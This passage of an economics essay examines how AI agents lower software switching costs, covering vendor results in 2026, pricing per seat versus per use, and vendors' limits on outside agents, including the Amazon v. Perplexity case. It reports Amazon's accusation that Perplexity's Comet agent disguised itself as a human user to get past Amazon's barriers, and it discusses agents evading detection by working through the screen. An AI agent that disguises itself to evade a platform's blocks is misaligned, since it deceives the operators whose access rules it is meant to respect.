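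Toll-free prices fell by about 14% for the average customer, and AT&T's overall margin on the average contract fell by 22%. Larger contracts had larger price cuts, as one would expect if heavy users had been the most locked in. Contracts signed after the announcement but before the change already included part of the reduction. The market was growing quickly, which should have worked against a fall in prices, because high switching costs give sellers with many new customers to win a strong reason to keep prices low. Prices also fell even though, according to Viard, some switching costs remained, such as renegotiating the contract and running two systems in parallel during the transition. An agent therefore need not remove every obstacle to switching to affect prices.

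The comparison with AT&T overstates the effect of agents in one respect. A regulator removed the same switching cost for every customer on the same day, and AT&T could not restore it. Agents reduce switching costs unevenly, and vendors can try to raise them again.

In *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, Fabra and Garcia conclude that switching costs are a concern mainly in concentrated markets. They model a dominant firm that charges more than its smaller rival and gradually loses market share. Higher switching costs slow this decline and keep average prices up for longer, but once the firms are of similar size, switching costs make them compete harder. By the same logic, agents that lower switching costs should help customers most in software categories where one vendor dominates, and those vendors also have the most customers to lose.

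### An agent as a converter

Long before AI agents existed, economists studied converters, which are adapters or emulators that make one technology partly compatible with another. An agent that translates payroll records between two vendors' formats fits this definition. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, analysed which technologies buyers adopt when they can buy converters. They found that markets often work badly without converters, but that converters can make matters worse.

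A converter can leave a group of firms worse off. Suppose ten firms exchange invoices, nine of them use application A, and the tenth slightly prefers application B. Without a converter, the tenth firm also chooses A, and every invoice arrives intact. With a converter, it chooses B, gaining $3 from using the application it prefers and losing $2 to conversion errors, for a net gain of $1. Each of the other nine loses $1 because some of the tenth firm's invoices now need correcting, so the group as a whole loses $8. The size of the loss depends on how well the converter works. *The Economics of Networks*, a survey by Economides, notes that Farrell and Saloner assume a converted combination is worth less to its user than a fully compatible system. Agents probably convert better than older adapters did, but some loss remains, as in the example of two vendors that define "base pay" differently.

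Farrell and Saloner also found that a firm that is the only supplier of a technology may want to make conversion costly. The two-period model gives a rough idea of how much this is worth. If an agent has cut the switching cost to $5, the vendor can charge $45. If the vendor pushes the agent's conversion cost back up by $15, for instance by charging for access to its API, it can charge $60, so it would gain from spending up to $15 per user on obstructing the agent. Competition among model providers does not protect the customer from this. In a model by Economides, a competitive industry supplies adapters at cost, but the makers of the underlying products decide how incompatible those products are, and so how much an adapter costs.

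A small vendor may welcome agents that connect its application to everyone else's. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, a later study of converters in digital markets, finds that unless network effects are very large, an established firm and a new entrant both do better by agreeing to offer converters cheaply. Without converters, buyers worry about choosing the product that others abandon, and the two firms have to compete for the whole market. Converters let each firm sell to the buyers who like its product best, which softens price competition. Customers get a wider choice, though they may pay more than they would in a price war.

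### Which software switching costs an agent lowers

How far s falls depends on what makes up the switching cost. The table breaks down the $150,000 that the firm in the payroll example would have spent on leaving its vendor without an agent, and the $60,000 it would spend with one. The split is illustrative, but the order reflects what agents do well.

| Source of the cost | What the firm has to do | Without an agent | With an agent |
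|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Export, convert and check records and pay history | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Integration | Reconnect the bank, the hiring application and the accounts | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff habits | Retrain clerks and put up with slower work for a while | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Compliance | Approve security, tax filing and audit records again | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Contracts | Negotiate new terms and leave the old ones | $10,000 | $8,000 |
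| Network effects | Give up benefits that depend on other users | $0 | $0 |

Data and integration costs fall the most, and most of what remains is the cost of checking. The switching cost also includes the risk of failure, and an increase in that risk can offset much of the saving. If a migration costs $30 per user in labour and has a 10% chance of a failure that costs $200, the expected switching cost is $50. An agent that cuts the labour cost to $5 but raises the chance of failure to 15% reduces the total only to $35.

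Integration can also become cheaper to redo. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer pays once for each vendor, from transaction costs, which it pays at every switch. Connecting an application has usually involved some of both. If a firm keeps the converters and tests that its agent wrote for the first move, returning to the old vendor should cost much less, and the firm can bring up that option when it next negotiates a renewal.

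Staff habits are harder to judge, because they hold even where there is almost nothing to learn. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. An agent could explain the new screens to clerks, or clerks could ask it to do the work, which would make the design of the screens matter much less. Clerks would then get used to the agent instead, and that habit may become one of the ties to a model provider. Institutions also have habits. In a study of American federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s, which Farrell and Klemperer also cite, agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor even after the analysis allowed for other reasons the vendor suited them.

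An agent can fill in a security questionnaire, collect evidence for an auditor and compare the new application's controls with the old one's. People still have to accept responsibility for the result, and they will want time to read it. Compliance might take a small design studio an afternoon, but at a bank it might cost more than everything else in the table combined. In that case, an agent would barely change what the bank's vendor can charge. The firm also has to approve any agent that has access to payroll data.

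Contracts involve two kinds of cost. One is the work of finding and comparing offers, negotiating, and checking that the vendor delivers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could do these tasks at very low marginal cost, since an agent can collect and compare many quotes in parallel. The other is what the customer must pay to leave an existing contract, such as the fees for the remaining term. An agent may spot a forgotten renewal deadline, but it cannot cancel the customer's obligation to pay those fees.

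Network effects hardly matter for payroll, so the table shows zero. They matter a great deal for a ticketing application that suppliers share or a popular customer-record application. Marro and Torr write that agents could end up "killing" traditional network effects, because users of different services could still reach each other. That is plausible where the benefit comes from exchanging messages or records. Agents do less to weaken benefits that come from people, such as the ease of hiring an administrator who already knows the application. If agents can write add-ons cheaply, the size of a vendor's marketplace should matter less.

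In the payroll example, the firm would still face a switching cost of $40,000 even if an agent did all the data and integration work perfectly and for free. Better models can reduce that $40,000 only slowly, and vendors can add to it. Farrell and Klemperer treat loyalty rebates as a switching cost that sellers create by contract. Suppose the payroll vendor offers to return 10% of its fees if the firm stays for three years. At $120,000 a year, the rebate is $36,000. If the firm left near the end of the third year, it would lose the rebate, and the cost of moving would be back to $96,000.

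## What has happened to software vendors so far

If agents are turning business applications into commodities, vendors should report lower renewal rates and thinner margins, and customers should change vendors more often. The price of a unit of work, such as a ticket handled or a payslip issued, should also fall. Renewals and switching are weaker tests because a vendor can keep its customers by cutting its price, as in the two-period example. Price would be the best test, but vendors publish little about what customers pay per unit of work.

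### Share prices and results in 2026

Investors have mostly acted as if AI will damage software vendors. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) estimates that software companies lost about $2 trillion in market value over the year to August. Salesforce's shares were then down about 20% for the year and 40% from their high. In January, ServiceNow, which sells software that routes requests and approvals through large companies, gave a stronger forecast than analysts had expected. According to Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026), this did not ease investors' fear of AI.

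The sharpest fall in share prices came on 29 October. The evening before, ServiceNow had reported more revenue than analysts expected and raised its target for AI contracts from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion, but forecast that growth in contracted revenue would slow from 21% to 18.5% at constant exchange rates. Its shares were down 19% that morning (Moadel, 2026, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*) and roughly 25% by the end of the day (Compton, 2026, *ServiceNow Earnings*). Salesforce lost 6% and Workday 5% in morning trading. A fund that holds software shares fell 5%, against 0.5% for one that tracks the wider American market. ServiceNow had traded at about $150 before the results. It closed at $99.37 on 16 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *ServiceNow Stock Falls $2.88 to Close at $99.37 on NYSE*).

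Salesforce reported results on 2 December, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Revenue had grown 13%, but the company forecast growth of only 8 to 10% for the next quarter, less than analysts wanted (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

The table compares each company's latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Most of the older figures are in the companies' own releases, ServiceNow (2025) and Salesforce (2025). The newer ServiceNow figures are in 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which also includes a Chinese translation of the company's earnings call. The newer Salesforce figures are in 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026), which summarises the company's filing with the US securities regulator.

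| | ServiceNow, to Sept 2025 | ServiceNow, to Sept 2026 | Salesforce, to Oct 2025 | Salesforce, to Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 22% | 20.5% | 9% | 13% |
| Growth in revenue contracted for the next 12 months | 21% | 20.5% | 11% | 14% |
| Renewal rate | 97% | 98% | — | — |
| Operating margin | 17% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 22.8% |
| Net income | $502m | $277m | $2.09bn | $2.03bn |

Salesforce's faster growth comes from its purchase of Informatica, a data-management company that contributed $470 million of the quarter's revenue. Without Informatica, revenue grew by between 8 and 9%, about the same as a year earlier. The purchase closed in November 2025, so the next quarter will be compared with one that already included most of Informatica's revenue, which explains much of the forecast slowdown. Analysts knew this but had still expected contracted revenue to grow 11%, while Salesforce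 forecast 9%.

ServiceNow's finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, gave two reasons for its forecast of slower growth. Some customers had renewed early, which moved their contracts from the fourth quarter into the third. ServiceNow also for now counts the work of engineers who help customers set up large AI projects as professional services, which takes about half a percentage point off subscription growth. Compton accepted that both effects were real but would have preferred to see growth speed up.

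The margins do not fit the prediction well. Salesforce's operating margin rose, and its operating profit grew by about a fifth. Its net income fell only because of items counted after operating profit, such as interest, tax or gains on investments. ServiceNow's margin nearly halved, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this to the cost of acquisitions. ServiceNow's adjusted profit, which leaves out many one-off costs, also slipped from 29% of revenue to 25%. That might be an early sign of price pressure, though the company blames acquisitions for this too.

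A renewal rate of 98% is strong, but it does not reflect price cuts, and it changes slowly. If all of a vendor's customers were on three-year contracts, with a third expiring each year, a sudden drop in the renewal rate from 98% to 80% would lose the vendor less than 7% of its customers in the first year. Both companies say that their contracts are getting longer. The published figures do not show whether customers are signing longer contracts because they are satisfied or because vendors offered them discounts to commit before agents improve.

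Other vendors' results vary far more. IDC's *The Aggregate Number Is Lying to You* (2026), from a market-research firm that advises both vendors and buyers, examined the earnings of 60 listed application vendors. Their combined revenue was growing at about 13%, compared with 12.1% for the whole market in 2025 and 11.5% in 2024. Atlassian, which sells project-management software, grew 28%. LivePerson, which sells customer-service chat software, shrank 12%, and Sprinklr, in a similar business, expected growth of about 1% in its next quarter. The slow rise in average growth is inconsistent with commoditisation across the whole industry, but the weak results are in customer service, where agents can already do much of the work.

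### Where customers are spending

AI providers received 8% of spending by customers of Zip, which sells software for approving and paying for purchases, according to Zip data reported in The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software*. The category includes Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 8% is not the model providers' share alone. A firm that replaces its help-desk vendor with Sierra has moved from one application company to another, although Sierra may pass some of the money on to a model provider.

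The sample isn't typical either. Zip names Dollar Tree, HP, Lyft, Prudential, Reddit and Snowflake among its customers. Technology companies and large corporations that chose a fairly new purchasing system probably buy AI earlier than the average firm.

AI's share of spending cannot by itself show that companies are moving money from traditional software to AI, although The Information presents the figure as further evidence of this. If a firm spent $1,000,000 on traditional software last year and this year spends the same amount plus $87,000 on AI, AI accounts for 8% of the total even though the firm has not cut its spending on traditional software.

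SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports an estimate from a Menlo Ventures survey that companies will spend $176.8 billion on deploying AI in 2026, up from $33 billion in 2025, and that 22% of this, about $39 billion, came out of software budgets. The diverted money would equal nearly 6% of the market for business applications, which IDC puts at almost $700 billion, while a growth rate of 13% adds roughly $80 billion to that market. Menlo invests in Anthropic and benefits from reports of booming AI spending, but that interest is less likely to explain its finding that most of the money came from outside software budgets.

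Ramp (2026), which provides company payment cards, found in its spring data that AI-native sales tools, those built around AI from the start, gained 5.3 percentage points of adoption in a year, while established ones lost 0.3. In product analytics, software that tracks how people use a product, newcomers gained 17 points and established vendors lost 4.5. Established vendors still took most of the spending. Firms may be trying new tools alongside their old ones, or leaving the old ones gradually as contracts expire.

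The best evidence that customers have actually replaced software concerns small tools. YipitData's *Who's Winning and Losing as Anthropic Scales?* (2026) found that firms that spend heavily on Anthropic drop narrow workflow tools unusually often. YipitData's earlier work on the 100 firms most committed to AI found that they replaced internal tools and workflows more consistently than they replaced large platforms. YipitData warns that the pattern doesn't prove that Anthropic caused any particular cancellation. Firms that buy a lot of AI may be quicker to change software of any kind.

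Spending on AI products has limits too. *AI Spending and Pricing Trends H1 2026* (Walters, 2026) used data from Tropic, another seller of purchasing software, to track net dollar retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier. For AI-native vendors it peaked at 136% in April, fell for two months and levelled off in July. But AI's share of spending kept rising, and established vendors in security, compliance and financial planning were growing unusually fast.

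### Why an agent breaks the price per seat

Most business software is charged per seat, with a monthly fee for each employee who can log in. Suppose ten support staff handle 5,000 tickets a month in an application that costs $100 per seat. The vendor receives $1,000 a month, or 20 cents per ticket. The firm then gives the tickets to an AI agent and keeps one employee to supervise it. The vendor now receives $100, or 2 cents per ticket, for storing the same records and applying the same rules. It has lost 90% of its revenue from that customer, even though the customer renewed and the list price did not change.

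A vendor can respond by charging for each action the agent takes in the application, or for each outcome, such as a resolved ticket. In the example, a price of 20 cents per ticket would restore the old revenue whether people or agents did the work.

A vendor that also supplies the agent has to pay for the model. Suppose its application costs $100 a month to run and each ticket needs 20 cents of model work. If it handles 5,000 tickets a month at 40 cents each, it takes in $2,000, spends $1,100 and keeps $900. That is the same profit it made when it sold ten seats, but its margin has fallen from 90% to 45%. Thinner margins may therefore mean only that a vendor has begun to sell labour along with software, and an investor who treats them as proof of commoditisation could be wrong.

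Under usage pricing, a customer who pays per action pays more when the agent takes twenty steps instead of five, and its bill is harder to predict than with per-seat pricing. With a price per outcome, the vendor and customer must agree on what counts as resolved, since a caller who gives up can look much like one who got an answer. Usage prices are also easier to compare, because buyers don't have to estimate how many seats each product requires. If one vendor charges 40 cents per ticket and another charges 30, the choice is simpler, so the new pricing could speed up commoditisation.

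ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told investors in October that the company's mixed pricing model was shifting further towards consumption. The company has also launched Flow, a service desk that customers can start using the same day and pay for by use. ServiceNow reported that customers' use of its agents had grown more than thirteenfold in the year to date but gave no starting figure, so the growth is hard to interpret. Salesforce still relies on per-seat pricing, which Marc Benioff calls "durable", but it also tracks usage. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, against 4 billion in an earlier period.

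IDC suspects that growth in customer-service and personnel software is weak because new usage and outcome prices are reducing vendors' seat revenue faster than new AI sales replace it. It advises buyers to get a written commitment on how a vendor will charge for any AI feature before their staff depend on it, because vendors can later start charging for a free feature.

Seat revenue can also fall because companies hire fewer people for reasons unrelated to agents, such as weak demand. This would reduce the number of seats but not the price of each one. This is hard to separate from the effect of agents, which can also slow hiring. A survey by Zip found that 17% of companies now require proof that AI can't do a job before they hire a person for it. However, Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that firms that invest heavily in AI increased their headcount by 10.2% in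 the two years after adopting it. This doesn't show that AI led them to hire, since growing firms can more easily afford both staff and AI. But it suggests that these firms are not yet cutting seats in large numbers.

### Whether systems of record keep their value

Vendors' main defence is that agents still need a system of record. Henriques argues that an agent working on a sale has to look up the customer, log each interaction and store the contract, and that years of history help it interpret this information. On this view, models are the commodity, cheaper models make the data more valuable, and firms would not trust a model to store their proprietary records in any case.

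Permissions and audit records also protect vendors. In the refund example, the payroll application limits who may lower a commission and records who did so and who approved it. An auditor needs one trusted answer, which is harder to get when copies of the data are scattered among several agents. PYMNTS's *B2B Software’s Next Competitive Moat Is Permission, Not UX* (2026) argues that employees will state the result they want and software will handle the purchase, approval and payment within the company's rules, so those rules will protect a vendor better than a well-designed screen. ServiceNow wants to extend its records to the agents themselves, listing who owns each agent, what it may do and which data it may see.

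The pessimists reply that an application can be necessary and still be cheap. Henriques describes, and rejects, a version of this argument in which Salesforce becomes a passive database that agents query occasionally, while the models capture the value. Nadella's account of business applications as databases with rules on top has much the same implication. What a vendor can charge depends on how hard it is to replace, and the alternative to Salesforce is another vendor's application or an ordinary database with good access controls. Salesforce could therefore lose pricing power even if customer records are never stored inside a language model.

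As in the payroll example, an agent saves far more on moving a customer's history than on rebuilding approvals, controls and the auditor's trust. If customers can export their data, vendors of payroll, accounting and other regulated records should therefore keep their customers longer than vendors whose main asset is a large store of contacts.

With ChatGPTforce, Salesforce's latest product, a salesperson can plan a meeting or update a sales record by talking to ChatGPT, without opening Salesforce. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce marketing executive, says the customer's existing permissions and controls still apply. Salesforce remains the system of record, but employees work in another company's product, so customers may start to question paying for Salesforce seats that their employees don't use.

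### Reading the sell-off

Software vendors' share prices can fall while their revenue grows, because a share price depends on profits decades ahead. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors want and the long-run growth rate of profits. If investors want a 10% return and expect profits to grow 5% a year forever, they pay 20 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 3%, they pay about 14 times, so the share price falls 29% even though next year's profit is the same.

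Compton cut the estimate of ServiceNow's fair price from $165 to $100, although the explicit forecasts hardly changed. The earlier valuation implied growth that would probably stay in double digits through 2045. In the new one, growth fades to the middle single digits by the late 2030s and 2040s. Morningstar handed the company to a new analyst at the same time, so the cut partly reflects a change of opinion about the distant future. Compton adds that AI could either help or hurt ServiceNow.

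The 2026 accounts support those who call the sell-off a mistaken panic. Henriques notes that annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months, and accuses investors of punishing winners along with losers. Still, $1.5 billion is about 3% of the revenue that Salesforce expects this year. Henriques also concedes that the list of vulnerable software companies is long, and that the bears have moved from predicting the death of the industry to predicting weaker pricing power and more expensive customer acquisition. One would expect that milder outcome from the economics of switching costs, and a year of high renewal rates does not refute the forecast. However, it has not come true at Salesforce, where the operating margin rose.

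Some of the selling had a different cause. On 16 October ServiceNow fell 5% and Salesforce 4%, and the software fund lost 4% while a fund of large technology companies lost 1.35%. Moadel (2026), in *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread*, linked this to doubts about who will pay for AI data centres. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by Ramp's customers grew 1.65% in October, or about 22% at an annual rate, far below the fivefold growth in Menlo's estimate. Slower AI spending should somewhat reduce the threat that vendors will be replaced, but it also hurts sales of their own AI products, and investors seem to have cared more about those sales that day.

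## How vendors control agents' access to their software

Marro and Torr consider interoperability unavoidable because an agent can operate an application through its user interface when the vendor withholds an API. A vendor can still forbid automated use in its contracts, limit or charge for API requests, detect and block agents, refuse bulk data exports, or give its own agent better access than outside agents. Several of the largest business software vendors did at least one of these in 2026. Most of them allow outside agents but cap what the agents do or charge for it.

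### Contract terms

Vendors can forbid by contract what their software would allow. In April 2026 SAP, the German company whose software runs finance, purchasing and production at many large firms, issued a policy that prohibits customers from connecting its APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes it endorses (SAP, 2026). The policy also forbids workarounds such as proxies and custom code, and SAP may slow, suspend or end the access of a customer that breaks it. If the 1,000-person firm kept its payroll in SAP, its refund agent would break the policy by choosing and making its own payroll calls.

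The wording seems to allow converters. For example, a program that an agent wrote to copy new recruits into payroll through a fixed series of documented calls doesn't plan or select anything. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* (2026) reports that Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, recommended ordinary automation through the public APIs for rule-based work. But a fixed program can't make the judgments a firm wants an agent for, such as whether a particular customer deserves a refund.

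Such terms are easy to write, and SAP has enforced licence terms in court before. In 2017, according to Techzine, a British judge ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP more than £54 million because people using Salesforce had reached SAP data indirectly. But the vendor loses goodwill by imposing them. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) reports that SAP's partners, which had built connectors from its data to Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce's Einstein, objected at once.

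Customers have the most influence before they renew. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* reports that DSAG, the German-speaking SAP users' group, asked for transition periods, published limits on fair use and protection for existing connections. DSAG also wants SAP to make its documentation a formal part of the contract before using it to restrict customers. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, told investors that customers would not have to pay to access their own data. *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* (Carey, 2026) warns customers not to rely on that assurance while the written policy differs from it.

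### Limits and fees

Each API request arrives with a key or login, so a vendor can count requests and refuse or bill those above a limit. Agents reach such limits sooner than people do. ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) reports that the SAP architect Christof Momm said in a webinar for another SAP users' group that agents with little context often resort to trial and error, which multiplies their calls.

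PYMNTS describes the rules at ServiceNow and at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. The Workday figures come from *Workday Flex Credits and the Platform Entitlement Clock* (2026) by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises buyers. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported Salesforce's plan in October.

| Vendor | Rule for outside agents | Status |
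|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Agents go through a layer called Action Fabric, with a charge for each action | Announced in May 2026 |
| Workday | An annual allowance of 2.5 to 6.5 million API requests, depending on company size, then 60 credits per 10,000 requests | Grace period ends on 31 January 2027 |
| Salesforce | Companies must register outside agents, as a step towards fees | Planned for November 2026 at the earliest |
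| Datadog | At most 5,000 requests a day or 50,000 a month through its MCP server, with exceptions | Reported in May 2026 |

Workday hasn't published the price of a credit, but its rates can be compared in credits. A self-service question to Workday's own agent costs 1 credit. An outside agent that needed 20 API requests to answer the same question would use 0.12 credits once the allowance ran out, plus the cost of running its own model. At those rates, the fee would not push customers towards Workday's agent. Workday explains in *Concept*, a help page for administrators, that it charges for API requests only after the customer has signed the new policy, so a customer can negotiate before signing.

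Techzine praises ServiceNow for opening twenty years of workflows and approval rules to any agent. Mark Murphy, an analyst at JPMorgan, called ServiceNow's charge for this access effectively a tax on customers who use outside agents with data they already store in ServiceNow. Both descriptions are accurate, since a vendor can open its software fully and still charge for every use.

The cost of having agents use the software through its screen limits these fees. Suppose the model work for a support ticket costs 10 cents through the API and 40 cents through the screen. The firm will pay the vendor up to 30 cents per ticket for the API, and above that it will have the agent use the screen. With 5,000 tickets a month, the vendor can collect up to $1,500, more than the $1,000 it earned from ten seats in the earlier example. If better models cut the screen cost to 20 cents, the vendor can collect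 at most $500. To charge more, the vendor must also keep agents from using the screen.

Carey advises firms to find out which agents already use each application, how they connect and under what terms, and to bring that information to the negotiation. A firm can also lower its bill by replacing repeated agent calls with a converter that makes fewer requests.

### Detecting agents on the screen

A website can look for agents by checking the network address a request comes from, how the browser identifies itself, and how fast and how regularly the visitor clicks. An agent that runs in a provider's data centre is easier to spot than one in the user's own browser, because the data centre sends many users' requests from the same addresses.

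Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes instructions from Perplexity's servers but works in the browser on the user's own computer, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Web pages therefore load on that computer, as they would for any shopper. Mondaq reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user to get past Amazon's barriers.

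Vendors that try to block agents also block some human customers. Suppose 1% of a shop's million daily visits come from agents, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of human visits. The shop then blocks 9,000 agent visits and 9,900 human visits a day. If it loosens the detector to block fewer people, more agents get through.

Detecting agents is easier in business software, where each login belongs to a known customer. A payroll vendor can see that one clerk's account changed 3,000 records overnight. But suspending that account on payday may stop the whole firm from paying its staff, so the vendor has reason to call the customer first. A customer with a legitimate purpose is better off declaring its agent and asking for written permission than having the agent imitate a clerk, because the vendor could then object to the disguise as well as the automation.

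### Slack, Glean and the refusal of bulk data

Search tools often copy a firm's documents into an index that they can search and rank quickly. Glean, which sells search and agents for internal company information, indexed messages from Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat application. Slack restricted such indexing in 2025.

On 29 May 2025, Slack announced new API terms in *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era*. They applied immediately to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). The terms prohibit outside apps from exporting data in bulk, keeping long-term copies or using the data in language models, according to lawyers writing in *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (National Law Review, 2025). Slack also cut how fast apps distributed outside its Marketplace can read messages, to one request per minute and 15 messages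 per request.

That rate allows 21,600 messages a day. If 1,000 employees each post 30 messages a day, they produce 30,000, so an index built at that rate falls further behind every working day. Glean told customers that the change would hamper their ability to use their own data, according to teiss' *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data, The Information reports*.

Slack has since given outside agents access through interfaces that it controls. In February 2026, Slack (2026) released an MCP server and a Real-time Search API, which let an agent query Slack's own search when a user asks a question. Glean stopped using one of Slack's older interfaces on 3 March and moved its customers to the new one. According to Glean's *Slack connector changes*, each employee must authorise the connection before private messages appear, and Glean can add its own ranking but cannot override the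 results that Slack returns. Customers also lost a daily digest feature. Full indexing continues only for customers with an exception from Slack, according to Glean's *Slack hybrid connector best practices*.

Glean still works with Slack, but Slack now determines which messages Glean can find. Salesforce sells its own agents, so it benefits when a rival's agent searches less well. The restriction may also have put off some buyers, because a firm that expects trouble getting its data out has reason to offer less for the application.

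Slack said in May 2025 that firms building custom applications for internal use would face no restrictions on accessing their Slack data. In October, Slack (2025) clarified that its distribution rules bind only apps distributed outside the organisation that made them. Glean can't use this exemption by giving each customer a copy of a standard app, because the terms treat such copies as commercial distribution. But a coding agent could write the 1,000-person firm its own indexing program. An agent can therefore weaken a vendor's block, although the firm would have to maintain the program and Slack could withdraw the exemption.

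SAP also bans large-scale data extraction outside the routes it endorses. ASUG reports that on 9 June 2026 SAP released a security patch that stops customers from extracting data through an internal interface called ODP-RFC. Customers can suspend the block while they migrate, but only until 31 December. In July, ODP-RFC was the only interface on SAP's prohibited list, and customers could still get the same data through a documented alternative. SAP's policy exempts exports that the law requires.

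### A bundled agent with better access

A vendor can let outside agents in while giving its own agent more access. SAP's agent, Joule, draws on SAP's Knowledge Graph, a map of how a company's finance, purchasing and personnel data fit together. According to Techzine, an outside agent can get this context only by asking Joule through A2A. Each request then involves two models, which Techzine says doubles the cost and delay. Joule also interprets each request anew, so the same request may not always lead to the same steps. This is a problem in regulated processes such as handling disputed card payments. By contrast, Salesforce's Headless 360, introduced in April 2026, includes more than 60 MCP tools that let outside agents run fixed actions directly.

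Requiring customers to go through the vendor's own agent works only if that agent is good enough for them to accept this. A DSAG survey cited by Techzine found that only 3% of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77% of those active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig disputes the survey because fewer than 100 organisations took part. SAP has set up a €100 million fund to help partners bring Joule to customers, which suggests that adoption needs support. Techzine argues that if Joule were clearly better, SAP would not need to force customers to use it.

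SAP loosened its position during the year. In the spring, Saueressig told Techzine that agents had to go through Joule. From July, SAP offered a gateway that turns existing APIs into MCP tools, and ASUG reports that customers may also use other companies' MCP servers "at their own risk". *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that at the end of October Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, claimed "full interoperability" through an agent gateway. That claim leaves the price of access open, and Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) warned of a price rise in 2027 that SAP had not yet discussed. A customer can compare Joule with an outside agent on its own tasks before accepting SAP's route for agents, and can ask SAP to fix the gateway's price for several years.

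### Whether the user's permission is enough

If a shopper wants an agent to use Amazon but Amazon objects, American law treats unauthorized access to a computer and breach of contract as separate questions.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from the 1980s, makes it a crime to access certain computers without authorisation and lets victims sue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' permission was not enough for a company to keep accessing their Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it by letter to stop.

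Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter and then sued. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case continued and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal. At the hearing in June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to AI (Law360, *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026).

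On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court began with the wording of the statute, which applies to "whoever" gains access. The court reasoned that this word covers people and companies, while the Assistant is a tool whose user reaches Amazon from their own computer. Amazon was therefore unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its servers. The judges also applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws narrowly, because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users of agents to prosecution. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

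On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling that rejected its bid to block Perplexity, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

The ruling covers only a preliminary order, the computer-access laws and one agent's design, and the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. An agent that runs on a provider's servers and logs in to a vendor's application would be closer to *Power Ventures*, because the provider's computers would contact the vendor's directly. Courts outside the western states may also read the statute differently.

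Permission also doesn't cancel a contract. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since it treats them as the ones accessing Amazon. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a software company, even though he believes ticket brokers ran the software themselves. Amazon might therefore still win on other grounds.

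For business software, the contract usually matters more than the CFAA. An employee's permission can't override the terms the employer signed, and the vendor rarely needs to go to court because it can suspend the account.

### Vendors' reasons and the right to send an agent

Security is the reason vendors give most often. Slack says its limits stop unvetted apps from extracting large amounts of customer data, and a copy of chat messages outside Slack does give attackers another target. SAP's Momm pointed to recent attacks through software suppliers and to known weaknesses in MCP servers. Prompt injection, described earlier, adds to these risks. But a rule based only on security would admit any outside agent that passed a review, whereas Slack's terms ban even reviewed apps from keeping long-term copies unless Slack grants an exception.

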